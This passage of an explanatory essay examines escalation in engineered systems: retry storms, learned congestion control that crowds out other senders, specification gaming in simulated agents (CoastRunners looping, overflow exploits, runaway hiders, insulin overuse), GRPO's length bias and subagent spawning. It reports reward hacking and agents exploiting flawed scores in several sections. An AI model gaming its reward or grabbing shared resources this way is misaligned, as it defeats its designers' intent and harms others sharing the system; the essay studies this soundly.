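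A test on a healthy system would hardly reveal this, because retries add the most load when the database is already failing. If each database attempt fails independently with probability q, the average number of attempts per user action is (1 − q⁶⁴)/(1 − q). The average is 1.1 when one attempt in ten fails, 10 when nine in ten fail, and 64 when all of them fail.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

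A retry storm can continue after the event that started it has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for such cases. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as a spike in traffic pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small model of this. A server handles three requests per round. If more than four are waiting, the excess requests time out and their senders submit copies, up to three per round. Suppose ten requests arrive at once and no new ones follow. The server handles three, leaving seven, which is three above the limit, so the senders submit three copies. In the next round, the server handles three more and the three copies arrive, bringing the queue back to seven. This repeats forever, with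 the server fully occupied by copies.

In the same model, a burst of nine requests clears in six rounds, but a burst of ten causes a permanent failure. Without resending, the model is an ordinary queue, and the burst of ten clears in four rounds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also prove that a system without a feedback loop cannot have a metastable state, though having a loop does not guarantee one.

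*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, surveys metastable failures in public incident reports. It found that retries were the most common reason these failures persisted, and it attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures.

Microsoft's Exchange email service had a long outage on 12 November 2026. Microsoft attributed it to a months-old software defect, increased traffic and the absence of about 14 per cent of server capacity, according to the summary of its incident report in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The system moved traffic from failing servers to healthy ones around the world, which spread the problem. At the peak, more than 80 per cent of the affected gateway servers had stopped responding, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered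 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026).

Recovery was slow because servers that came back were, as Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna put it, "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic" (ABC Audio, *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage*, 2026). That traffic could include first requests as well as retries. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), an outside analysis of traffic data, names client retries as a cause of the delay and puts the whole outage at almost 18 hours. Retries may therefore have prolonged the outage, but Microsoft attributes its start to other causes.

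Adding servers or fixing the original fault may not end such a failure. In Google's example of a service that collapses at 11,000 requests per second, reducing the load to 9,000 would probably not help, because most servers would still be down. If only a tenth of the servers were healthy, the load would have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second.

To prevent retry storms, Google recommends exponential backoff with random variation, so that clients do not all retry at the same moment. Jacobson had already noted that, in theory, backoff cannot guarantee stability if the number of users is unlimited. A popular website comes closer to that case than the networks of 1988 did, because new visitors keep arriving and each makes a first attempt.

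Google also recommends retrying at only one layer and setting a retry budget, a cap on all the retries that a server may send in a given period. In the example with 10,100 requests per second, a budget of 1,000 retries per second would keep the load at or below 11,100, whereas ten attempts per request let it reach 27,000. In September 2026, Uber's engineers described a system called error ownership, which is meant to distinguish retries that help from retries that make an overload worse.

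### Congestion controllers that learn

TCP's response to loss comes from rules that people wrote. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, instead trained an agent called Aurora to choose its own sending rate. At short intervals, Aurora raises or lowers the rate by up to 2.5 per cent. It bases the choice on recent delays and on how many of its packets the receiver acknowledged. Its reward is

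10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

where throughput is in packets per second, latency is the delay in seconds and loss is the fraction of packets that receive no acknowledgement.

Aurora does not have to slow down after every loss, which is an advantage if it can distinguish random loss from congestion. If a faulty wireless link drops 3 per cent of packets at any sending rate, the penalty is 60 points whether the agent sends quickly or slowly, so slowing down only reduces its throughput. CUBIC, the version of TCP that Linux uses by default, cuts its rate after any loss, so it leaves much of such a link unused.

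When congestion causes the loss, the weights in the reward decide whether backing off pays. Suppose that Aurora sends x packets per second into an overloaded link of capacity C, and another sender holds a fixed rate of y. If the router discards the same fraction of each sender's packets, Aurora's throughput is Cx/(x + y) and its loss is 1 − C/(x + y). With the queue already full, delay no longer changes, and one more packet per second changes the reward by about

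C(10y − 2,000)/(x + y)².

This is negative when y is below 200, so Aurora gains by backing off. When y is above 200, Aurora gains by sending more, no matter how overloaded the link is, because each extra packet takes capacity from the other sender. The threshold of 200 is the loss weight divided by the throughput weight. Raising the loss weight to 8,000 raises the threshold to 800.

For example, on a link that carries 500 packets per second, with a competitor sending 300, Aurora can send 200 without loss and score 2,000 points before the penalty for delay. If it sends 400, about 286 get through and 29 per cent of its packets are lost, for a score of 2,286. If the full queue adds a tenth of a second of delay, the score falls by only another 100. With a loss weight of 8,000, sending 400 would score 571 before the delay penalty, so Aurora would do better to send 200.

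Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with a single sender on each simulated link. In that setting y is zero and causing congestion never benefits the agent, so training gave it no experience of crowding out a competitor. They warned that it might still treat ordinary TCP traffic unfairly. An agent trained alongside TCP might even learn to cause losses, because TCP would respond by sending less, which frees capacity.

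Later work found problems when Aurora shared a link. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two Aurora senders trained together on a simulated datacentre network never reached a stable division of the bandwidth. The paper attributes this to each agent's limited information and the other's changing behaviour. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added constraints during training to keep Aurora from becoming a "bandwidth hog" that continuously raises its sending rate.

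Mbrice and Liu (2026) measured what happens when Aurora competes with CUBIC in *Fair-Aurora*, a student project that used a simplified simulator and one training run per setting. Aurora's average throughput was 9.5 times CUBIC's. Raising the loss weight from 2,000 to 8,000 reduced the ratio to 5.2, a change in the direction the arithmetic predicts. But the ratio overstates the harm to CUBIC, which lost on average only 24 per cent of the throughput it had when alone. This suggests that CUBIC used little of these links even without a competitor.

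Mbrice and Liu also penalized the agent whenever it exceeded its estimated fair share. Against an unmodified Aurora, an agent with a penalty weight of 2 took 2.3 megabits per second and left its competitor 1.3. With a weight of 5, it took 3.1 and left 0.4. They suggest that the agent had learned to claim the link early, while it was still alone and the penalty did not apply, and then to hold its position. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain part of the reversal. The milder penalty did not help against CUBIC, a different competitor, where it raised Aurora's advantage from 9.5 times to 13 times.

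## Actions that cost nothing: simulated bodies, games and a commander with free units

Aurora's reward penalizes delay and lost packets, so sending more can lower its score. Many simulated tasks have no such penalty. If more of an action always helps a little and is never penalized, no finite amount of it is best, and training can keep raising the amount even when the agent already succeeds almost every time.

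### A commander with free units

Suppose a commander in a war game sends x units against a fixed force of 10 and wins with probability x/(x + 10). Ten units win 50 per cent of battles, 90 win 90 per cent and 990 win 99 per cent. If the reward counts only victories, adding units always raises the expected reward, because the chance of winning keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it.

A price changes this. If a victory is worth 1 and each unit costs c, the expected reward is

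x/(x + 10) − cx.

One more unit raises the chance of winning by about 10/(x + 10)², which is the slope of x/(x + 10). Adding units pays as long as this gain is larger than c. The best number is therefore the one at which (x + 10)² = 10/c, or

x = √(10/c) − 10.

If the penalty c for each unit sent is 0.001 of a victory, 10/c is 10,000, its square root is 100, and subtracting 10 gives a best number of 90 units. With a penalty of 0.00001, the best number is 990, and it grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the formula gives zero or less, so the commander does best to send nobody.

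A penalty for sending units still leads to waste if it is too small. Suppose that each unit is worth 0.001 of a victory but the penalty is only 0.0001. An agent that maximises this reward sends about 306 units and wins 97 per cent of its battles. After subtracting the full value of the units, each battle is worth 0.66 of a victory on average, compared with 0.81 if the agent had sent 90.

The price also gives the commander a reason to give up. Against a fixed force of y units, the best number is √(y/c) − y. With c at 0.001, that means sending 90 units against 10, 250 against 250 and none against 1,000. If units are free, sending more pays against a fixed force of any size. (An opponent who responds by adding units of its own is a different problem.)

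### How training keeps climbing

Many training methods estimate the slope of the reward and change the policy slightly in the direction that increases reward. Suppose each update adds 100 times the slope to the number of units, x. At 10 units the slope is 0.025, so an update adds 2.5 units. At 990 units the slope is 0.00001, so an update adds 0.001 units. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, (x + 10)³ rises by 3,000 per update. A commander who starts with 10 units then reaches 90 after about 330 updates, 990 after about 333,000 and 9,990 after about 333 million.

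The commander's force grows because each larger force scores slightly better than the one before, not because of losses. It keeps growing even when it wins 99 battles in 100, whereas a martingale bettor returns to the first stake after a win.

The shrinking gains do not limit the size of the force either, because the number of units has no ceiling. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves that when a quality score has a ceiling, the gains from repeated improvement must shrink towards zero, because their total cannot exceed the room that is left. The commander's win rate has such a ceiling, so from 50 per cent it can rise by at most 50 points.

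Chance variation hides the slope long before it reaches zero. Raising the force from 990 units to 1,090 increases the chance of winning by 0.09 percentage points. A researcher would need about 23,000 battles at each force size for that difference to equal its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. The number of units may then drift or appear to settle, although a larger force would still earn more reward on average. In other cases the number rises until it reaches a limit on the action or the simulator, or until training ends.

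### Tall creatures and numbers that overflowed

A reward with no upper limit may never level off. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and that some added a somersault to travel further.

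Taller creatures could score higher just by falling over. When a rigid pole of height h topples with its foot in place, its centre of gravity moves sideways by h/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of h/20 metres per second, so a 2-metre pole scores 0.1 and a 20-metre pole scores 1. The score rises in proportion to height, at least until the pole is so tall that it is still falling when the time runs out. Sims stopped the trick by letting each creature settle before the program began to measure its movement, so height no longer raised the score, though the program still didn't penalize it.

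Peter Krcah had a harder time when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the highest point that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a motionless tower. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first, swung its foot into the air and scored almost ten times higher. The new measure prevented creatures from scoring by standing still, but it continued to reward height.

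Neither program enlarged a creature because it had failed. Taller bodies spread because they scored higher.

A simulator can also penalise an action but fail to register the penalty. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to stop aircraft on a runway. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. Each hooked onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program set the braking pressure on the drums. The program had to brake smoothly and stay within the limits of the aircraft, the pilot and the braking system, so large forces should have lowered its score.

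Lehman and colleagues report that almost perfect programs evolved suspiciously early, even for heavy bombers. The programs had produced forces too large for the simulator to store, and such a number can wrap round to zero, much as a four-digit counter shows 0000 after 9999. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft and gave a perfect score, so the penalty for force applied only at ordinary levels. Random changes to a program can jump from gentle forces to enormous ones, whereas a method that improved the score in small steps would probably have stayed among the gentle forces. Because the enormous forces appeared almost at once, a long run of failures cannot have driven them up. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, since every program depends on it.

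Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student evolved a neural network with exponential output units, so adding 1 to a unit's input multiplied the coordinate of the move by about 2.7. An input of 14 placed a piece more than a million squares away. Other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. If a piece were a million squares away along both axes, a program that stored every square would need about 10¹² of them.

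The game penalized the distant move no more than a nearby one. Unlike adding units for the commander, moving farther away gave no further benefit once the opponent had crashed. Lehman and colleagues report that the network made such moves right away, so it was not reacting to a losing position.

### Motors at full power

When an agent isn't penalized for using more of an action, it often stops only at the action's limit. Many simulated robots choose a force between −1 and 1 for each joint many times a second. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) examined why trained agents so often choose one of the two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control.

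Their explanation comes from optimal control theory. In the systems they analyse, the value of an action a is ba minus a penalty for the action, where b measures how much a push in the positive direction helps. Without the penalty, the value is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the range. The best action is therefore full force whether a positive b is small or large.

The form of the penalty on actions matters as well as its size. Suppose b is 0.6. With no penalty, the best action is 1. If the penalty equals the size of the action, any push loses more than it gains, so the best action is 0. If the penalty is the square of the action, the value is 0.6a − a², which is highest at a = 0.3. Only the squared penalty makes a moderate push best, because each further increase adds more to the penalty than the one before.

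The experiments fit this account. Seyde and colleagues trained agents with four learning algorithms on standard simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk. Agents that could choose any force between two extremes tended towards the extremes. Agents limited to only the two extremes generally performed about as well. In a task that penalized actions to some degree, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it. It used full force for the swing and almost none for the balancing.

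The agents used full force on tasks they had mastered, so it was not a response to failure. Nor is it always a mistake, because it is often the fastest way to get a body from one state to another. Abrupt switching wears out the parts of a real robot, but an agent in a simulator that leaves out wear faces no penalty for it.

Penalizing actions reduced extreme ones but could also keep agents from learning the task. When Seyde and colleagues made rewards rare and penalized every action, agents that could choose small actions learned to keep the penalty low and never found the reward. Agents restricted to the two extremes could not reduce the penalty this way, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks. A designer who penalizes effort too early in training may therefore get an agent that does nothing.

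### Collecting the same points again

An agent can also repeat an action that carries little penalty instead of making it larger, as did the boat in the game CoastRunners, mentioned earlier as an example of specification gaming. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

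The number of laps kept rising here until the game ended, and later laps earned as much as early ones. Losing a race did not trigger the circling, since the reward depended on the number of targets, not finishing order.

Game designers often add points along the way because a reward given only for finishing comes too rarely to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues note that such extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every position a value and rewards each move by the change in value. The targets in the lagoon gave points again on every lap. With potential-based rewards, a boat that gains 5 points going up the course loses 5 on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing (leaving aside any discount on later rewards).

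*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in combat tasks based on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. They could have won sooner, so defeat did not prolong the fighting.

Dharna and colleagues also recount an early version of a hide-and-seek game in which agents could travel any distance without penalty. The playing field had no edge, and the hiders had a head start. They learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, out of the seekers' sight. This strategy always won, so it was not a response to losing. The researchers then added walls around the field and a penalty that depended on how far an agent went outside it.

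### More capable agents and missing prices

These accounts don't show whether more capable agents are more likely to exploit a missing or badly set penalty. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed proxy rewards in an Atari game and simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment. They trained each agent on a proxy, then measured the true reward, which represented what a designer would want.

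More training produced the clearest divergence over time between the proxy and true rewards. In the Atari game Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell.

By contrast, when Pan and colleagues gave an agent finer control over a simulated car's acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy reward it was trained on stayed roughly the same. They varied the control by rounding the acceleration to coarser or finer steps.

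Agents with larger networks often scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward, and the change was sometimes abrupt. In a traffic task that rewarded average speed, agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped the cars before the junction, which sped up the other traffic but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. That count is based mainly on network size and does not include the Riverraid proxies.

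The diabetes simulation comes closest to the commander with free units. The agent chose insulin doses, and the proxy included health risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further and used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that treatment by the larger networks cost more overall. At those prices, an extra unit pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a visit by at least about 1 in 4,200.

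All of these were small, specialised agents by present standards. Dharna and colleagues, writing in August 2026, argue that foundation models, which are large models first trained on internet data, still exploit flawed rewards and can make the problem worse. Their evidence is 26 cases from across machine learning. These cases show that the problem has persisted, but because they were chosen for being surprising, they cannot show how often it occurs or whether it grows as models become more capable.

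### Trained agents in strategy games

No published case appears to show a trained agent in a strategy game producing more and more units after defeats, though these games seem a likely place to find a real version of the commander. This may be partly because units in these games are not free. A player has to gather resources and build production facilities first, and resources spent on units can't be used for anything else.

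The usual scores do not necessarily reward large armies either. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced a widely used version of the game for training agents, describes a running score that totals a player's resources, research, units and buildings. Training a unit leaves the score unchanged, because the unit counts for as much as the resources spent on it, but losing the unit lowers the score. An agent that maximises this score has a reason to keep its army out of danger. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that an agent trying to improve the score could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base and win.

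Some trained agents favour mass production or constant attack for reasons other than losing. The network in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) preferred heavy unit production and new bases, but it had learned from recordings of skilled human players who do the same. An agent in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) attacked in repeated waves that stayed small, at about ten basic units each. It had trained against only one easy opponent.

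The closest match is an agent for Generals.io, an online game of territory and armies. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that when the agent trained against itself without extra rewards, it spent most of its time gathering its army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off. Adding a potential-based reward shifted its play towards building an advantage and avoiding needless risks, and the resulting agent won 71.9 per cent of games against the version without it. The paper describes the aggression as the agent's general style and doesn't link it to earlier defeats. To show escalation, researchers would have to compare what an agent commits after losing battles with what it commits after winning them.

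One recent agent responds to defeat by changing strategy. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into a strategist, which picks one of 192 combinations of commands, and an executor, which moves the units. The strategist records how often each combination has won against each type of opponent. A loss lowers the estimated win rate of the combination in use, which makes the strategist more likely to choose another.

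The new combination may call for growth, and in one test a command to grow raised the average number of new workers from 0.91 to 2.23. But the strategist chooses commands by their record of wins, so larger production has an advantage only if it has won more often. Against the two strongest opponents it had not met in training, the system won 97 and 34 per cent of games, compared with 55 and 1 per cent for an agent without a separate strategist. The record of wins was fixed during those tests, so a defeat in one game did not affect the next.

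## Longer wrong answers: a training rule that penalises failure less when it is longer

Training could enlarge the imaginary commander's army even when the commander was winning nearly every battle. A widely used method for training language models can lengthen answers in a similar way, but there the growth comes from failures. The method penalises each token (a short word or part of one) in a wrong answer less when the answer is longer, so wrong answers may grow longer with each training update.

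The method became well known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, and its answers kept getting longer as its scores improved. Many researchers took the extra length as a sign that the model was learning to check its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the training formula might account for some of the extra length.

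### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a checking program usually gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

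If half the answers are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers have an advantage of −1. The update makes the tokens in right answers more likely and the tokens in wrong answers less likely. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, because the reward doesn't show which step went wrong.

In simplified form, training tries to make this quantity large:

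(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ) Σₜ rᵢₜ.

Here G is the number of answers in the group, Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and Lᵢ is its length in tokens. The ratio rᵢₜ is the model's probability of writing token t of answer i after the update, divided by its probability before the update. The full formula also limits how much an update can gain by changing these ratios.

The bias comes from dividing by Lᵢ. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one. On average, the update has the same effect as removing the division and scoring the short answer −0.01 and the long one −0.001. Training therefore favours the longer wrong answer. Among right answers, it favours shorter ones, because they receive more reward per token.

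A wrong answer scores below zero at any length, so the model always does better by answering correctly. The incentive to add tokens also weakens as the answer grows. Lengthening a wrong answer from 100 tokens to 200 reduces the penalty by 0.005, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 reduces it by less than 0.0001. But the penalty also shrinks with length, so training does little to discourage long wrong answers once the model writes them.

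### Hard questions

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, tested how the difficulty of training questions affects answer length. They sorted geometry questions by how often a model that reads both images and text solved them in eight attempts. Training only on hard questions, which the model solved at most a quarter of the time, made its answers much longer but barely more accurate. Training only on easy questions made its answers shorter and more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the division by length, which penalises longer wrong answers less, because most answers to hard questions are wrong.

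That explanation is incomplete, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the right answers together have the same weight as the wrong ones. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL in Name Only?* that each right answer counts for more than each wrong one when fewer than half are right.

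Hard questions can still raise the average length, because more of the answers are wrong. Suppose all eight answers have 500 tokens, and training shortens the right ones by 10 per cent and lengthens the wrong ones by 10 per cent. The average then rises to 525 tokens if six answers are wrong, and falls to 475 if six are right.

GRPO pushes wrong answers to be longer only on questions that the model sometimes solves. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards all equal the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. When the model succeeds one time in ten, every answer is wrong in 59 per cent of groups of five and 19 per cent of groups of 16.

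### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, so every token in the two wrong answers above would receive the same penalty. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

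They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics with both methods. With both, answers grew longer as rewards rose. When the rewards began to level off, GRPO kept lengthening the answers, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. The paper plots these lengths but doesn't list the numbers. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

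The researchers list average answer lengths on 500 mathematics questions for R1-Zero and the model from which DeepSeek trained it. Right answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times longer. The division by length should have made wrong answers grow faster than right ones, so their similar growth suggests that something else caused much of the increase. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out answers that reached the length limit, and because R1-Zero got fewer and probably harder questions wrong.

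Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, an older training method whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because the model learns from blocks of text of equal length.

Samineni and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. As they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, its right answers became only slightly longer, while its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer.

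Learning from wrong answers seems to have caused at least some of the lengthening. When the researchers trained the same model only on its right answers, it also made fewer mistakes over time, but its wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones. If the wrong answers had lengthened just because the model was by then failing only on the hardest questions, which call for long answers, they would probably have become longer than the right ones here too.

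### Evidence that the effect is small or runs the other way

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) accept that the division creates a bias but consider it minor in GRPO. Right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, so the pushes towards shorter and longer answers largely cancel.

They found a larger effect in a related method called GSPO, where it shortened answers. GSPO compares the old and new probabilities of a whole answer instead of each token, and it leaves an answer out of the update once its probability has changed too much. Under the usual settings, the probability of a right answer can rise further than the probability of a wrong answer can fall before the answer is left out. Wrong answers are therefore left out more often, and the preference for short right answers dominates.

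When the researchers trained a vision-language model with each method and changed nothing else, GRPO lengthened its answers and GSPO shortened them. But when they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, answers grew longer under GSPO too.

Liu, Yin and colleagues then cancelled the division in GSPO by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. With this change, answers averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 in one text model and 11,014 instead of 6,757 in a larger one. Average accuracy rose from 37.3 to 41.3 per cent in the first model and from 68 to 80 per cent in the second, though the two models were scored on different sets of tests. The researchers credit the longer answers, but the change also altered how much each answer counted in training.

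Removing the division lengthened answers in this study and shortened them in the Dr. GRPO study. These results are compatible because the division favours both short correct answers and long wrong ones, and removing it undoes whichever effect was stronger.

A smaller comparison also points to a weak effect in GRPO. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model after 100 steps of GRPO with one from late in training, on 100 primary-school mathematics questions. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at about 212. The paper calls this a "length explosion", but the rise is only 5 per cent. It may also be due to chance, because the paper's models solved more than 80 per cent of such questions after GRPO training, which would leave about 20 wrong answers or fewer.

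The size of the effect may depend on how much answers to the same question vary in length. If they were all equally long, dividing by length would not favour any of them. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that GRPO left wrong answers much longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Early in its training, the standard deviation of answer lengths within a question was 1.1 times their mean. In a model that had already learned to write long answers by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was 0.45, and GRPO training was more stable.

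### When longer answers help

Longer answers can also reflect useful work, so a designer may want a model to write more after failing. Xiao and colleagues describe two earlier methods that deliberately encourage longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

They also give figures for R1-OneVision, a vision-language model trained partly on another model's long answers. On hard geometry questions, it averaged 835 tokens and solved 10.2 per cent, while the model it was built on averaged 412 tokens and solved 5.5 per cent. On easy questions, it wrote almost twice as much as the original model but solved slightly fewer (69.5 per cent compared with 72.7 per cent).

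Phrases that suggest careful reasoning are weak evidence that the extra length helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues found passages of apparent self-checking in DeepSeek's model even before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. On nearly half of the questions they compared, R1-Zero's answers with such passages were no more accurate than its answers without them.

Nohara and colleagues looked for the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained three small models with several ways of controlling length, at different strengths, and tested the resulting versions on mathematics and programming. In many cases accuracy rose with average length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where it scored 24.7 per cent with a length penalty, averaging about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5 per cent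 without one, averaging more than 12,000.

Two of the three models were exceptions to this pattern on the harder 2025 AIME. Their scores kept rising as their answers grew longer, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for one and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for the other. The researchers suggest that even the longest answers they tested there were shorter than the best length.

Past the peak, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, even though a single answer was no more likely to be right. For example, a model might answer two questions ten times each. With short answers, it is right nine times on the first question and four times on the second. Its other six answers to the second question are all the same wrong answer. With long answers, it is right six times on each question, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its most common answer is now right on both questions instead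 of one, but its accuracy has fallen from 65 to 60 per cent. Longer answers are more useful to someone who can ask many times and take the most common answer than to someone who asks once.

### Limits, penalties and their costs

A token limit stops an answer at a fixed length, and an answer that hasn't reached its conclusion by then counts as wrong. How much this lowers accuracy depends on how the model was trained. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 54.7 per cent with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 28.5 per cent with a limit of 3,000. The score of another model of the same size, OpenReasoner-Zero, fell only from 45.9 to 43 per cent.

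Raising the token limit may not help an answer that has gone far off course. When Nohara and colleagues raised the limit in their tests from about 32,000 to 64,000, most answers that had hit the first limit also hit the second.

A length limit also leaves the bias in place during GRPO training, because wrong answers that reach the limit receive the smallest penalty per token of all the wrong answers to a question. Liu, Yin and colleagues added a gradual penalty near the limit. Their text models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and answers longer than 28,672 tokens lost a growing amount of reward, up to 0.3 at the limit. A right answer earned 1 point before this deduction, so even a very long right answer scored well above a wrong one.

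Other methods penalise length throughout. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), one of those that Nohara and colleagues tested, subtracts

β × length × share of the group's answers that are right,

where β sets the strength and the share has a small minimum value. If β is 0.00001, an answer of 10,000 tokens loses 0.09 points on a question that the model solves nine times in ten, and 0.01 points on one that it solves one time in ten. The penalty therefore allows more working on hard questions. It also applies to wrong answers, so it directly discourages long failures, whereas two of the other methods tested favour shorter answers only among the right ones.

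Length penalties can improve accuracy or reduce it. A moderate penalty raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME by about five percentage points, but on the 2025 AIME, the versions of two models that wrote the shortest answers scored about eight points below the versions that wrote the longest. The best penalty strength differed between models and methods.

Changing the division by length did not reduce average accuracy in the studies of Dr. GRPO and GSPO, though in the GSPO study it made answers longer, so each took more computation. A more drastic change is to train only on right answers. In tests by Samineni and colleagues on Countdown, this lowered the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 53.6 per cent, from 71.4 per cent with GRPO, but raised the score of a model a third of the size to 44 per cent, from 37.7 per cent with GRPO.

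Training only on short answers can make a model's answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tried a method called GFPO. In their version, the model writes 16 answers to each question and learns only from the eight shortest. The two models they trained this way wrote longer answers than they did with no length control. The researchers suspect that the method discarded the long wrong answers before the update could penalise them.

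## More agents after failure: subagents in language-model systems

When a model fails at a task, it can write a longer answer, and the harness around it can also start more agents. Each extra agent is another run of a model, with its own conversation and cost.

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to start the new agent. Usually the main agent writes a request describing a job. The harness opens a new conversation with that description, runs a model on it and passes the final report back to the main agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) explains that subagents in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, work on the same files as the main agent. If subagents can start other subagents, their number can multiply, as retries can when several layers of an online service each retry a failed request.

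Some harnesses have a fixed rule that starts another agent whenever the last one fails, so every added agent follows a failure. Others let the main agent decide whether to delegate. A developer can also train a model to delegate by rewarding it for the whole team's result. With these last two methods, the model may add agents even when nothing has failed.

### A fixed rule that adds an agent after each failure

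*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed rule for adding agents on 40 computer-security puzzles. One agent works on a puzzle with a small budget and can ask for more. If it fails, the harness starts another agent and gives it a summary of the earlier attempts. This continues until an agent succeeds, the puzzle reaches a limit on agents or money, or the harness stops because the agents have found nothing important.

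The agents on a puzzle work one after another, each starting with the same budget, so the total grows in roughly equal steps, like that of a gambler who keeps betting a fixed stake. Under a martingale, the budget would double with each new agent.

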